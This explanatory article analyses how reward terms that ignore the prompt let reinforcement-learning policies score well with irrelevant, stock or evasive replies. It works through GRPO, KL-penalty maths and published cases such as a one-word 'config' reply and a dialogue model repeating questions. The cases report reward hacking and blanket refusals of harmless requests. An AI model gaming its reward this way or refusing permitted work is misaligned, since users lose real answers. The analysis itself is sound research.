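# Rewards that check a response's properties but not whether it answers the prompt

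## How reward terms are built and what each one reads

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a language model. The model writes responses to a large set of prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring rule is often a sum of several terms. Some terms check for properties that developers want in any response, such as being in the right language and containing no abuse or looping phrases.

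Suppose a user asks why the sea is salty, and the model replies, "Regular walks are good for the heart, and many people enjoy them in the morning." A toxicity classifier gives the reply 1 because it finds nothing offensive, a repetition check gives it 1 because no phrase is repeated, and a language detector gives it 1 because it is in English. The reply scores 3 out of 3, the same as a correct explanation of how rivers carry dissolved minerals into the ocean. All three scores are correct, but no term in the reward compares the reply with the question.

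### The training objective

The model being trained is usually called the *policy*, written π. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A prompt can have two parts, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate symbol for each. The *request*, x, is the task or question, and the *constraint*, c, limits the form of the response, y. In an example from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the request is "write a recipe for tiramisu" and the constraint is a ban on using any word twice, which makes the request harder to fulfil. Many prompts have no constraint, and the reward is then a function r(x, y) of the request and the response.

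In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the next action takes place. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard setup for language models is simpler, because one prompt and one response make up the whole episode and the reward applies to the complete response. The user has no later turn in which to repeat the question, so nothing later in the episode can make up for what the reward leaves out.

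The objective that training tries to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second part is the *KL penalty*. It compares the policy with a *reference model*, π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separating: a large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

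Published values of β are small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, used 0.04. Yoon and colleagues used 0.001, as did *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper on that company's reasoning model. If the policy produces a response a thousand times as often as the reference model would, the log ratio is about 6.9, so the penalty is about 0.28 at the higher setting and 0.007 at the lower one. By comparison, each passed check in the example about the sea adds a full point. Implementations often average the penalty over the words of a response, so these figures are only a rough guide. The reference model can also change during training. DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps when training DeepSeek-R1.

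The KL penalty matters a great deal for relevance because it depends on the prompt through the reference model's probabilities, π_ref(y | x). The prompt therefore enters the objective even when no reward term takes it as input.

### From a group of scores to an update

The training algorithm in much of the work on this subject is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses from the policy and computes a reward for each: 64 responses in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, 8 in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues. It then converts the rewards r_1, …, r_G into *advantages*:

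A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in response i receives the same advantage A_i. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero has no effect. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities. The KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss, so it doesn't change the advantages.

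Here is a group of four responses to the question about the sea, scored with the three checks from the opening example:

| Response | Toxicity | Repetition | Language | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Remark about morning walks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Correct answer with one sentence repeated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Correct answer that slips into French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

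The rewards have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The update reinforces the irrelevant remark as strongly as the correct answer, and it lowers the probability of two responses that explain why the sea is salty.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards within the group. All four responses passed the toxicity check, so deleting that column would change nothing. If all four had passed everything, every advantage would be zero and the reward would give no direction. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), a paper on exploration in reasoning models, points out that the group also offers little guidance on hard problems, where most sampled responses score 0. Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the size of the differences. Rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 2.9 yield the same advantages as 3, 3, 3 and 2, so if the responses otherwise tie, even a lightly weighted term can determine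 the whole update.

### What each term reads

A reward term *reads* something if that thing is among its inputs, however the term works inside. The inputs matter here because they determine whether the term can compare the response with the prompt. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, sorts them by architecture, which helps someone building one but does not show whether a model takes the prompt as input.

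A *prompt-independent term* depends only on the response y, so it has the form r(y) and gives the same response the same score whatever the prompt. For example, the repetition check in *R3S* (2026), a method for training models to reason in several languages, returns 1 if it detects no degenerate repetition and 0 otherwise.

A *constraint check* reads the constraint and the response but not the request. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 constraints for a benchmark called IFBench, such as "Include exactly {N} numbers in the response", and paired each with a short Python function that tests for it. Reinforcement learning that uses such functions as the reward goes by the name IF-RLVR (the letters stand for instruction following and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For a prompt with n constraints, Yoon and colleagues define the reward as the share that the response satisfies:

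r_ver(c, y) = (1/n) · Σ v_i(c_i, y)

with v_i equal to 1 if the response satisfies constraint c_i and 0 if it does not. The request x appears nowhere in the formula. In one of their examples, the request was to explain a Python function and the constraint ruled out using any word more than five times. After IF-RLVR, the model replied with the single word "config", and passed. The same model had also passed before that training, with a three-sentence explanation. The check gave both replies full marks. A language model grading how well each one answered gave the explanation 7 out of 10 and "config" 1.

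A *relevance term* is one whose value depends on whether the response addresses the request. If the request has a known answer, ordinary code can compute such a term. The accuracy reward in *DeepSeek-R1* compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the stored solution, and for programming problems it runs the model's code against test cases. The repetition check, the constraint checks and the accuracy reward are all *programmatic checks*, meaning fixed code that has no learned weights, takes little compute to run and gives consistent results from one run to the next. Whether a programmatic check reads the request depends on what its author wrote it to compare.

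Most requests for advice, explanation or prose have no stored solution, so developers use learned scores. A *preference reward model* is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response together. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or an AI system has labeled the better one. In the standard version that Lambert describes, the model's probability of preferring y_1 to y_2 is σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If y_1 scores 2 points higher than y_2, the model predicts about an 88% chance that y_1 is preferred. Adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

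An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades responses according to written instructions. Yoon and colleagues adapted their judge's instructions from Pyatkin and colleagues. Under these instructions, the judge gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10, taking into account helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The grade is meant to measure how well the response answers the request, so this literature calls it *response quality*. *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of responses that pass the constraint checks. Some systems use several kinds of reward term at once. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines code that checks the explicit constraints with two LLM-judge scores, one against a list of criteria written for the prompt and one for the response as a whole.

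Some terms in real systems are hard to place in this scheme because they read the prompt without checking whether the response answers it. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes training a system that suggests follow-up queries, with a reward that compares the language of the suggestions with the language of the user's query. This term uses only the query's language, so the same suggestions get the same score for any two English queries, and the term can't distinguish relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones in the same language. For questions of relevance, it belongs with the prompt-independent terms.

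A toxicity reward may or may not depend on the prompt. A plain toxicity classifier that receives only the response, as in the example about the sea, is prompt-independent. DeepSeek-AI's safety reward model is harder to classify. DeepSeek-AI trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and its formula takes only the response as input. But the paper's formula for its helpfulness model also omits the prompt, even though that model is meant to assess "the utility and relevance of the response to the user". The notation is probably shorthand in both places, so it is weak evidence that the safety model ignores the prompt.

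### Reward hacking and the missing signal

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that fails the reward's purpose. It can involve exploiting a bug, but it doesn't have to, as the remark about walks shows. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert distinguishes the broader problem, over-optimization, from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized model improves at what the reward measures, even on new examples, but the reward doesn't quite measure the goal. For example, a policy that produces clean but irrelevant English on prompts it has never seen has generalised well.

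Policies can exploit learned scores too. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. It added preference-based rewards for general requests only in the last 400 steps of its final stage. Adding a term that takes the request as input therefore doesn't guarantee relevance, which is part of why researchers disagree about where the relevance signal should come from.

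One view is that the KL penalty already keeps responses relevant, because the reference model answers requests and the penalty keeps the policy close to it. Another is that a preference reward model or an LLM judge should score the whole response, because a good overall judgement has to consider whether the response answers the prompt. A third is that relevance needs its own reward term, such as one based on the probability of the response given the request without the constraint.

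Whatever the source of the signal, a designer must decide how to combine it with the other terms. Suppose answering the question adds a fourth point in the example about the sea. The totals become 4, 3, 3 and 3, and the advantages are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The remark about walks now loses probability, but the two flawed answers lose just as much. Suppose instead that answering is a *gate*, meaning that the other terms count only if the response answers the question. The totals are then 3, 0, 2 and 2. The remark's advantage drops to −1.61, while the two flawed answers rise to +0.23. Published systems use both methods. *DeepSeek-R1* adds its terms together. *R3S* reverses the gate, so a correct answer earns nothing unless it is also well-formed, free of repetition and in the right language, while a wrong answer that meets those conditions still earns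 0.1.

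## How toxicity, repetition and language checks are met without answering

A reward term that ignores the prompt gives a sentence the same score for every prompt, so a policy could earn the term's maximum by always producing one top-scoring sentence. How easy such a sentence is to find depends on how the term computes its score.

### The checks one at a time

Toxicity scores usually come from a text classifier. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses one trained on 160,000 online comments labeled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. The reward is minus the classifier's estimated probability that a text is toxic. A dull sentence about the weather scores very close to the maximum of 0. A good answer to a question about a war or a crime may score slightly lower because it needs words that also appear in abusive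 comments.

Repetition penalties count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, defines the penalty with its default settings as

R_rep(y) = −(1 − unique 3-grams / total 3-grams)

A response with no repeated 3-gram scores 0, and the score approaches −1 for one that loops endlessly. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a system for detecting forged images and text, uses the same formula. The *Reward Function* page for ms-swift, another training library, describes a version that counts words instead of tokens.

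The one-word reply "Yes" gets the perfect score of 0, because TRL gives 0 to any response too short to contain a 3-gram. The formula also covers only one response at a time, so a policy could give every user the same sentence without penalty. A real explanation of why the sea is salty can score lower: "Rivers carry salt to the sea. Water leaves the sea as vapour, but the salt stays. Rivers carry salt to the sea every year, so it builds up." Counted in words, this reply has 26 3-grams, of which 22 are distinct, so it scores −0.15.

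*HAPO* (2025) trains models to reason more concisely, using a reward based on correctness and length. Adding a penalty for repeated 3-grams shortened the responses further, but accuracy fell by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three mathematics benchmarks. *HAPO* suggests that the penalty was too strong, which seems plausible because a mathematical argument has to restate the same expressions.

A language check either identifies the language of the whole response or measures the share of its words that are in the target language. Under the second method, when the target is English, a one-word response in English scores 1.0, and so does a fluent English paragraph on the wrong subject. An answer that quotes a foreign phrase scores slightly less.

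Short replies can easily avoid length penalties. In one penalty included in TRL, the score is 0 up to a threshold, then falls linearly to −1 at the length limit. With a limit of 100 tokens and a margin of 20, a response of up to 80 tokens scores 0, and a 90-token response scores −0.5.

If the reward favours length instead, a model can raise its score by padding. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward based on both correctness and length. In TRL's implementation, a very short wrong answer scores −1 by default, and a wrong answer at the maximum length scores −0.5. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore gain half a point by writing more. With enough training, the paper's model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. An n-gram penalty shortened the reasoning and improved test results. The reward included correctness throughout,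 but that gave the model little guidance on questions it could not solve.

Format checks look for a pattern in the text. TRL's version gives 1.0 if the response puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, and 0.0 otherwise. The documentation's example of a passing response has "This is my reasoning." inside the tags and "This is my answer." after them. This response would pass for any prompt, even though it contains no reasoning or answer.

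Rewards of this kind don't always damage the answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that training on mathematics problems with rewards for format and length, and no stored solutions, improved results on mathematical reasoning. Early outputs were repetitive, mostly because they repeated the command that boxes a final answer, but this stopped after 15 training steps. A model trained on correctness went through the same phase. Because the reward did not check whether answers were right, the gain probably came from abilities the model already had. A policy may not learn an easy way to earn the reward even when one exists.

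### Replies that pass every check

Some stock replies pass all these checks. The table below shows three of them alongside the earlier explanation of why the sea is salty. The total is the share of English words plus the repetition and length penalties. For the last column, the four replies form one GRPO group.

| Reply to "Why is the sea salty?" | English words | Repetition | Length | Total | Advantage |
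|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for asking! I hope your day goes well." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| "That's an interesting topic. What made you think of it?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| "Rivers carry salt to the sea..." (in full above) | 1 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | −1.73 |

Of the four replies, only the one that answers the question loses probability. A toxicity classifier should pass all four, and a format check would not separate them either, because a model can put tags around stock reasoning as easily as around real reasoning.

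Being short also helps the stock replies pass, because each extra sentence could repeat a phrase, include a word the classifier flags or push the response over the length limit. A competent model rarely samples three stock replies in a group of four, however. Whether training moves the model toward them depends on whether, among the responses it actually produces, those that pass the checks tend to be those that answer the prompt.

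### A dialogue model with five rewards

Saleh and colleagues tested several such rewards, separately and together, on VHRED, a small dialogue model they had trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations. They defined five rewards for its replies. They measured similarity between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence.

| Reward | How it scores a reply | Reads the user's turn? | Weight when combined |
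|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Higher if an emoji-prediction model associates the reply with positive emotion | No | 0.15 |
| Question | Positive if the reply has both a question word and a question mark | No | 0.25 |
| Repetition | Negative for reusing words from the model's own earlier turns, apart from question words and very common words | No | 0.50 |
| Semantic similarity | Higher if the embeddings of the reply and the user's turn are close | Yes | 0.05 |
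| Toxicity | Minus the classifier's probability that the reply is toxic | No | 0.05 |

Saleh and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale before combining them, so the weights are a fair guide to each reward's influence. Rewards that ignore the user's turn had 95% of the weight. Even the similarity reward is a poor measure of relevance, because a reply that copies the user's question gets the highest score. They chose it to encourage paraphrasing and a matching style, which are useful in conversation, but a reply can do both without answering the question.

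In training, the model talked to a fixed copy of itself that played the user. Each conversation opened with a random sentence from the training data and continued for three turns on each side. Saleh and colleagues kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to degenerate and drift off topic. Their two main training methods were REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusted the probability of each word, and their own method, VHRL, which also adjusted a vector that the model uses to plan a whole utterance.

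The question reward was the easiest to exploit. Under REINFORCE, the model quickly learned to ask one question over and over, and it scored higher on the question metric than the VHRL model did. But when 100 online workers chatted with the bots for at least three turns each and rated them from 1 to 7, the REINFORCE question model got only 2.39 for quality. The VHRL model trained on the same reward got 3.27, the best quality rating of any single-reward model.

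Workers also rated *contingency*, the degree to which a bot's replies depended on what the user had written, which makes it the closest of their ratings to relevance. These are the scores for models trained on one reward at a time:

| Reward used alone | REINFORCE | VHRL |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 2.73 | 2.22 |
| Sentiment | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Toxicity | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| Repetition | 2.30 | 2.84 |
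| Question | 2.31 | 2.88 |

The similarity reward produced the highest contingency under REINFORCE but the lowest under VHRL, so including the user's turn in the reward did not reliably make replies depend on it. Similarity did not guarantee contingency in a Transformer model without reinforcement learning either. The model did well on the similarity metric but scored only 2.34 for contingency in a separate round of ratings, and Saleh and colleagues describe it as prone to monologue.

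That round also used four methods to train VHRED on all five rewards together, and the result depended on the method. Contingency, the rating for responsiveness, rose from 2.47 for the original model to 2.80 after REINFORCE and 2.67 after VHRL. It fell to 2.02 after a version of VHRL that trained the planning and wording parts of the model in alternation, and to 1.98 after Batch Ψ-learning, an earlier method that learns from a fixed set of conversations. The increases suggest that training almost entirely on rewards that ignore the user's turn doesn't always make a model less relevant, but the tables give no margins of error and some of the differences may be noise.

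The increases may have been possible because VHRED was not very responsive to begin with. In a sample dialogue, a user asks VHRED how it is, and it says it is in its third year of high school and looking for a job. When the user wishes it luck with the search, it asks about the most dangerous thing the user has ever done. Modern instruction-tuned models are much more responsive from the start, so the experiment is weak evidence about how these rewards would affect them.

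The samples from the trained models also vary in how well they respond to the user. The model trained on toxicity responded to an insult with "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me". The sentiment model answered "hello!" with nearly the same line about its sunroom, but said it was having "a great time". Both replies suit their rewards but have little to do with what the user wrote. The question model asked what the user did for fun and, after the user mentioned reading, asked what the user liked to do in life. The similarity model did better. After some talk about hobbies, it told the user that it liked video games too, but when the user asked for its favourite, it replied "do you play?" These few samples can't show how common such replies were.

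Saleh and colleagues argue that a combination of partly conflicting rewards is harder to exploit than any one of them. This holds for a repeated question, which earns the question reward but loses points for repetition. The combination forces variety, but a cheerful new question on a random subject each turn would still satisfy four of the five rewards and lose only on similarity, which has a weight of 0.05.

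### A GRPO run that collapsed

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, an undated blog post, describes a much smaller experiment with a newer model. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The code was close to a tutorial from Hugging Face, with a KL penalty added at β = 0.001. The whole reward was

r(y) = −|20 − number of characters in y|

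Any 20-character string gets the highest possible score, which is 0. "Sorry, can't answer." has 20 characters, so it would have gotten that score as a summary of any post in the dataset.

The model didn't find that solution. Less than 1% of the way through the data, it was filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. The post gives the length of these outputs as 256 characters, which would earn a reward of −236. "Training collapse" describes this better than the post's term, "reward hacking", because the policy ended up with a very low reward. All eight responses in each group had the same length and therefore the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty drove the updates.

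According to the post, the model produced this nonsense "for every prompt". The outputs no longer depended on the prompt in any useful way, though the post includes no test of whether the digits varied between Reddit posts. The KL penalty did not restore the summaries. The measured divergence dropped to about 0.05 and stayed there while the nonsense continued. This is probably because once a response starts with random digits, the reference model also assigns high probability to more digits, so continuing adds little to the penalty.

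It isn't clear why the outputs grew so long. Digits take up few characters per token, so switching to them may have reduced the character count at first, but a string of random digits has no natural place to stop. Another possible cause is a missing minus sign in the reward function. In *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, a user on Hugging Face's forum pointed out that the tutorial's function lacked the minus sign and so rewarded long outputs. The function printed in the blog post has the minus sign, so this mistake could explain the long outputs only if the run used different code.

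The post suggests remedies including a larger model, a lower token limit, a higher KL penalty and an LLM judge that penalises incoherent text. Such a judge would have penalised the random digits but not "Sorry, can't answer", which is coherent.

### Refusal as the cheapest harmless answer

Refusing can be the right response to a dangerous request. But a refusal also scores well on harmlessness when the request was fine, and it takes much less skill than a careful answer.

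Researchers met this problem early in the training of chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many policies from earlier in the project gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on *red-team* prompts, which people write to provoke harmful output. To earn that score, a model only has to recognise which requests look harmful, and the researchers expected this to be easier to learn than being helpful. More harmlessness comparisons would not obviously have helped, because if refusing is already the least harmful option, there is little left to improve. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

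*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up on training assistants with AI feedback, traces the habit to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs when comparing responses. After one objectionable question, the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, even though the later questions were different. The new aim was an assistant that still declined harmful requests but always explained why.

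Explanations can make a response harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) includes a case in which a model called Beaver-v1 refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed knives and guns, so all the harm was in the explanation. A policy that has to avoid harmful content and gets no credit for explaining itself is safest if it stops after the first sentence.

One way to change this is to stop treating a bare refusal as fully harmless. The guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, required annotators to score a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offered a useful next step or tried to reduce the harm. Scores of 2 or 3 required a detailed explanation that dealt directly with the issue. This reduces the reward for a blanket refusal, but it does so by adding part of the relevance requirement to the harmlessness score.

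More recent work suggests that reward models still have this problem. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Those trained only on harmlessness did best overall, but those trained only on helpfulness did better on tests where the model should respond instead of refusing, including the "should respond" part of XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting unnecessary refusals. Training on both kinds of data didn't remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

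Refusals also vary in how much of the request they deal with. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 query-response pairs. Some responses refused flatly, while others gave general information without actionable details, which the researchers call partial compliance. Partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal, but the nine language models studied rarely used it and the six reward models undervalued it. Users liked full compliance best even when the study had assigned them a malicious motive, so their approval can't replace a safety judgement. Still, a safe response can engage with the question, and a reward that treats all safe responses alike doesn't encourage a policy to do so.

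*DeepSeek-R1* assigned each general query to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the response. Because of this split, the helpfulness model could not lower the score of an unnecessary refusal on a safety query.

### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

*DeepSeek-R1* also shows what a prompt-independent check looks like when it has a correctness term beside it. An earlier model in the project sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that it writes before its final answer. To discourage this, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward:

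R_language = words in the target language / all words

computed over the chain of thought. Used alone, this reward would be as easy to satisfy as any other language check. One word of reasoning in the right language would score 1, whatever the problem.

For mathematics and programming problems, however, DeepSeek-AI added the language reward to the rewards for accuracy and format. Suppose the accuracy and format rewards are each 1. A stock reply with the right format and language then scores 2. A correct answer in the right format gets 2 plus its share of target-language words, so it scores 2.7 even if 30% of its words are in the wrong language. The stock reply can tie with a correct answer only if the correct answer's reasoning has no words in the target language. The language reward still matters most when a problem is too hard, because if none of the 16 responses in a GRPO group is correct,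 they all get the same accuracy reward, and language and format determine the whole update.

DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of the language reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward and held steady with it. With the reward, performance on a mathematics benchmark was comparable, and performance on a coding benchmark fell slightly. DeepSeek-AI plotted the results but did not state the size of the drop, which it accepted because people find text in one language easier to read.

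*Think Natively* (2025), a paper on reasoning in many languages, shows that the accuracy term alone doesn't keep a model's answers in the language of the question. Removing the language reward from the paper's training method improved accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. Accuracy and language consistency can also vary separately after training. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports tests of the same distilled 7B model that DeepSeek-AI had used, in eight languages and at four levels of difficulty. Accuracy generally fell as the problems got harder, whereas consistency depended on the language. The model was consistent in English and Chinese but not in others, including Arabic, French and Swahili.

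The accuracy reward protects against off-topic replies only on prompts with stored solutions. DeepSeek-AI also applied the language reward to non-reasoning prompts, where a fluent reply on the wrong subject could earn it in full. Only a learned reward model's score could penalize that reply.

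## Why combined checks can reduce relevance

A stock reply can pass every check, but whether training favours it over a real answer depends on how the two replies score, how often the reference model gives each, and how large β is.

### The best policy without a KL penalty

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of K prompt-independent terms, R(y) = w_1·r_1(y) + … + w_K·r_K(y), ignoring the KL penalty for now. With a limit on length, there are finitely many possible responses, so at least one of them, y_max, has the highest R. No policy can average more than R(y_max), and a policy that gives y_max for every prompt averages exactly that, so it is optimal. Changing the weights or adding another prompt-independent term may change which response scores highest, but giving one response to every prompt will still be optimal.

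If every question has a relevant answer that scores as high as y_max, a policy that gives those answers earns the same reward as the policy that always repeats y_max. In the earlier example about the sea, however, the explanation scored 0.85 and the stock replies scored 1.00.

Constraint checks require slightly more variety because the highest-scoring response can change with the constraint, but it still doesn't have to change with the request. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to use exactly five numbers in an explanation. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. The same reply would pass for any other request with that constraint.

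### What the KL penalty changes

With the penalty included, the objective for a single prompt x is

Σ_y π(y | x) · [R(y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

and the policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logs and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

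β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this proof. The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics and control theory and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

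The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by exp(R(y)/β), a factor that doesn't depend on the prompt. The prompt affects Z(x) only through π_ref, so all of the optimal policy's dependence on the prompt comes from the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. In those terms, prompt-independent checks provide evidence about whether a response is clean, but not about whether it answers the prompt.

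The KL penalty also relates to an argument that Yoon and colleagues make with Bayes' rule. For a request x and a constraint c, the response with the highest probability p(y | x, c) maximises log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x). The constraint checks approximate the first term, and Yoon and colleagues point out that the reward omits the second. The KL penalty restores a similar term, because the most probable response under the optimal policy π* maximises R(y) + β · log π_ref(y | x). But this term weights the log-probability by β, which is often tiny, and the reference model's probability is conditional on the constraint as well as the request.

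### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a question with probability 0.9 and gives a stock reply with probability 0.1. The answer has R = −0.5 because it loses half a point on the checks, and the stock reply has R = 0. Z(x) cancels when one probability is divided by the other. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, states the resulting rule for any two outputs, and for these two it is

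π*(answer) / π*(stock) = [π_ref(answer) / π_ref(stock)] · exp((R(answer) − R(stock))/β)

The reference odds are 9 to 1 and the reward gap is −0.5, so the odds at the optimum are 9 · exp(−0.5/β).

| β | Factor exp(−0.5/β) | Answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.06 |

The rewards are the same in every row. The two replies are equally common at β ≈ 0.23, and the stock reply is more common at lower values.

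A relevance term that adds a bonus b for answering can offset the gap. At β = 0.1, the split is even when exp((0.5 − b)/0.1) = 9, which gives b = 0.5 − 0.1 · ln 9 ≈ 0.28. This is smaller than the half-point gap because the reference model is already more likely to answer. Restoring the share of responses that answer to 0.9 takes the full 0.5. At smaller values of β, the reference model has less influence, so even an equal split needs a bonus close to 0.5.

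A reference model that answers more reliably gives more protection. If it gives the stock reply only once in a thousand times, the answer's share at β = 0.1 is 0.87 instead of 0.06. But halving β to 0.05 reduces that share to 0.04, so a more reliable reference model only lowers the β at which the stock reply becomes more common than the answer.

These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop far from it. At β = 0.001, a value used in published work, the formula would make answers so rare that no one would ever sample one, and no training run gets that far. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that GRPO and similar algorithms optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective. The formula is more useful for working out which way training pushes than for forecasting where it ends. (How developers choose β in practice is a separate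 matter, taken up later.)

### The covariance condition

The same calculation works for any feature of a response that the reward doesn't measure. Call the feature f. It could be 1 for a response that answers the question and 0 for one that doesn't, or it could be a grade. Let λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the reference model and larger values mean more pressure from the reward. The optimal policy at a given λ satisfies

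log π_λ(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + λ · R(y) − log Z_λ(x)

As λ increases, the first part stays fixed, the second grows at the rate R(y), and log Z_λ(x) grows at the rate of the average reward, E_λ[R]. A response therefore gains probability if its reward is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Averaging f over these changes gives

d E_λ[f] / dλ = E_λ[f · (R − E_λ[R])] = Cov_λ(f, R)

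So the average of f changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Relevance falls while responses that answer the question tend to score lower than other responses to the same prompt, rises while they tend to score higher, and does not change while relevance and reward are uncorrelated.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this approach to study why models come to agree with users' false beliefs. Their exact formula for the total change, in the notation used here, is Cov(f, exp(R/β)) / Z(x), with the covariance taken under the reference model. If f is 0 or 1, the initial rate simplifies to

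p · (1 − p) · (average R of answers − average R of non-answers)

where p is the reference model's probability of answering. In the worked example it is 0.9 · 0.1 · (−0.5) = −0.045. The loss is slow at first, speeds up as the split approaches even, when the rate is −0.125, and slows down again once answers are rare.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. They measured the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses across several models and datasets, and the gap predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. They studied sycophancy using learned rewards, so their result supports the general method more than any claim about toxicity or repetition checks.

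The covariance can change sign as the policy changes. Consider a reference model that answers 90% of the time (R = −0.5), produces looping text 9% of the time (R = −2) and gives a stock reply 1% of the time (R = 0). Non-answers average −1.8, well below the answer's score, so a little training makes the policy more relevant. The answer's share rises to 97% at β = 0.5. By then the looping text has almost disappeared and the main alternative is the stock reply, which scores higher than an answer, so further training lowers the answer's share to 92% at β = 0.25 and 38% at β = 0.1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the "hacking threshold" and gives conditions under which there is at most one. An early improvement in relevance is therefore poor evidence that further training on the same reward will be safe.

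### When answers score lower

The covariance with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances:

Cov(f, R) = w_1 · Cov(f, r_1) + … + w_K · Cov(f, r_K)

Each check separately raises or lowers relevance, and the weights on the checks determine whether it rises or falls overall. One check that slightly favours responses that don't answer the prompt may do little harm, but several together can outweigh the reference model's tendency to answer.

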